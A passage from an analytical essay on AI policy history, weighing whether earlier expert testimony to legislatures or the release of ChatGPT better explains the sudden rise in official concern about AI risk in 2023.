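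ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for most of what changed, and the officials and experts point to it too. Clark began his hearings with it, and Blumenthal had opened an earlier hearing with a speech that it wrote. Bengio told the senators that systems like ChatGPT had led him and other leading researchers to expect human-level AI sooner. The Commons committee said in its interim report that the recent rate of development had made debates about governing AI "less theoretical", according to SCL's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee issues interim report on governance AI* (2023).

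The timing also matters, because concern rose suddenly in many places, which a common cause explains better than a handful of hearings spread over seven years. If testimony had caused this, concern should have risen first where witnesses had testified, and soon after they did. But the Lords committee on AI heard Bostrom in 2017 and dismissed superintelligence in 2018. Then, within a year of ChatGPT's release, the Senate was discussing extinction, the Security Council had held its first meeting on AI, and Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety, five years after the Lords committee recommended a global summit.

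ChatGPT can't explain some of these events, because they came before it. The Commons opened its inquiry in October 2022 to examine the government's plans for regulating AI. Two US senators introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022, and EU governments were already arguing over general-purpose AI, which FLI had asked them to regulate. The European case is the best evidence that any of these organisations influenced a law. But FLI's influence came from proposing wording during a negotiation, and a speech to a committee would probably have achieved much less.

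Earlier witnesses may still have influenced which policies officials turned to once they were alarmed. The proposals of 2023 and 2026, from government measurement to testing before release, are largely those of 2016 to 2018. But several of the people are also the same, which could explain the similarity. Amodei helped write the paper that Brockman presented to the Senate in 2016, and Russell has been addressing governments since 2015. They could repeat their advice to a more attentive audience, whether or not anyone there remembered the earlier testimony.

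Gary Peters was the senior Democrat at Cruz's hearing in 2016, introduced the catastrophic risk bill with Rob Portman in 2022, and chaired the November 2023 hearing at which Acemoglu spoke. His remarks at the two hearings do not show a continuous concern with catastrophic risk. In 2016 he talked about road deaths, and in his 2023 opening statement he talked about bias, surveillance and civil liberties and did not mention machines escaping control.
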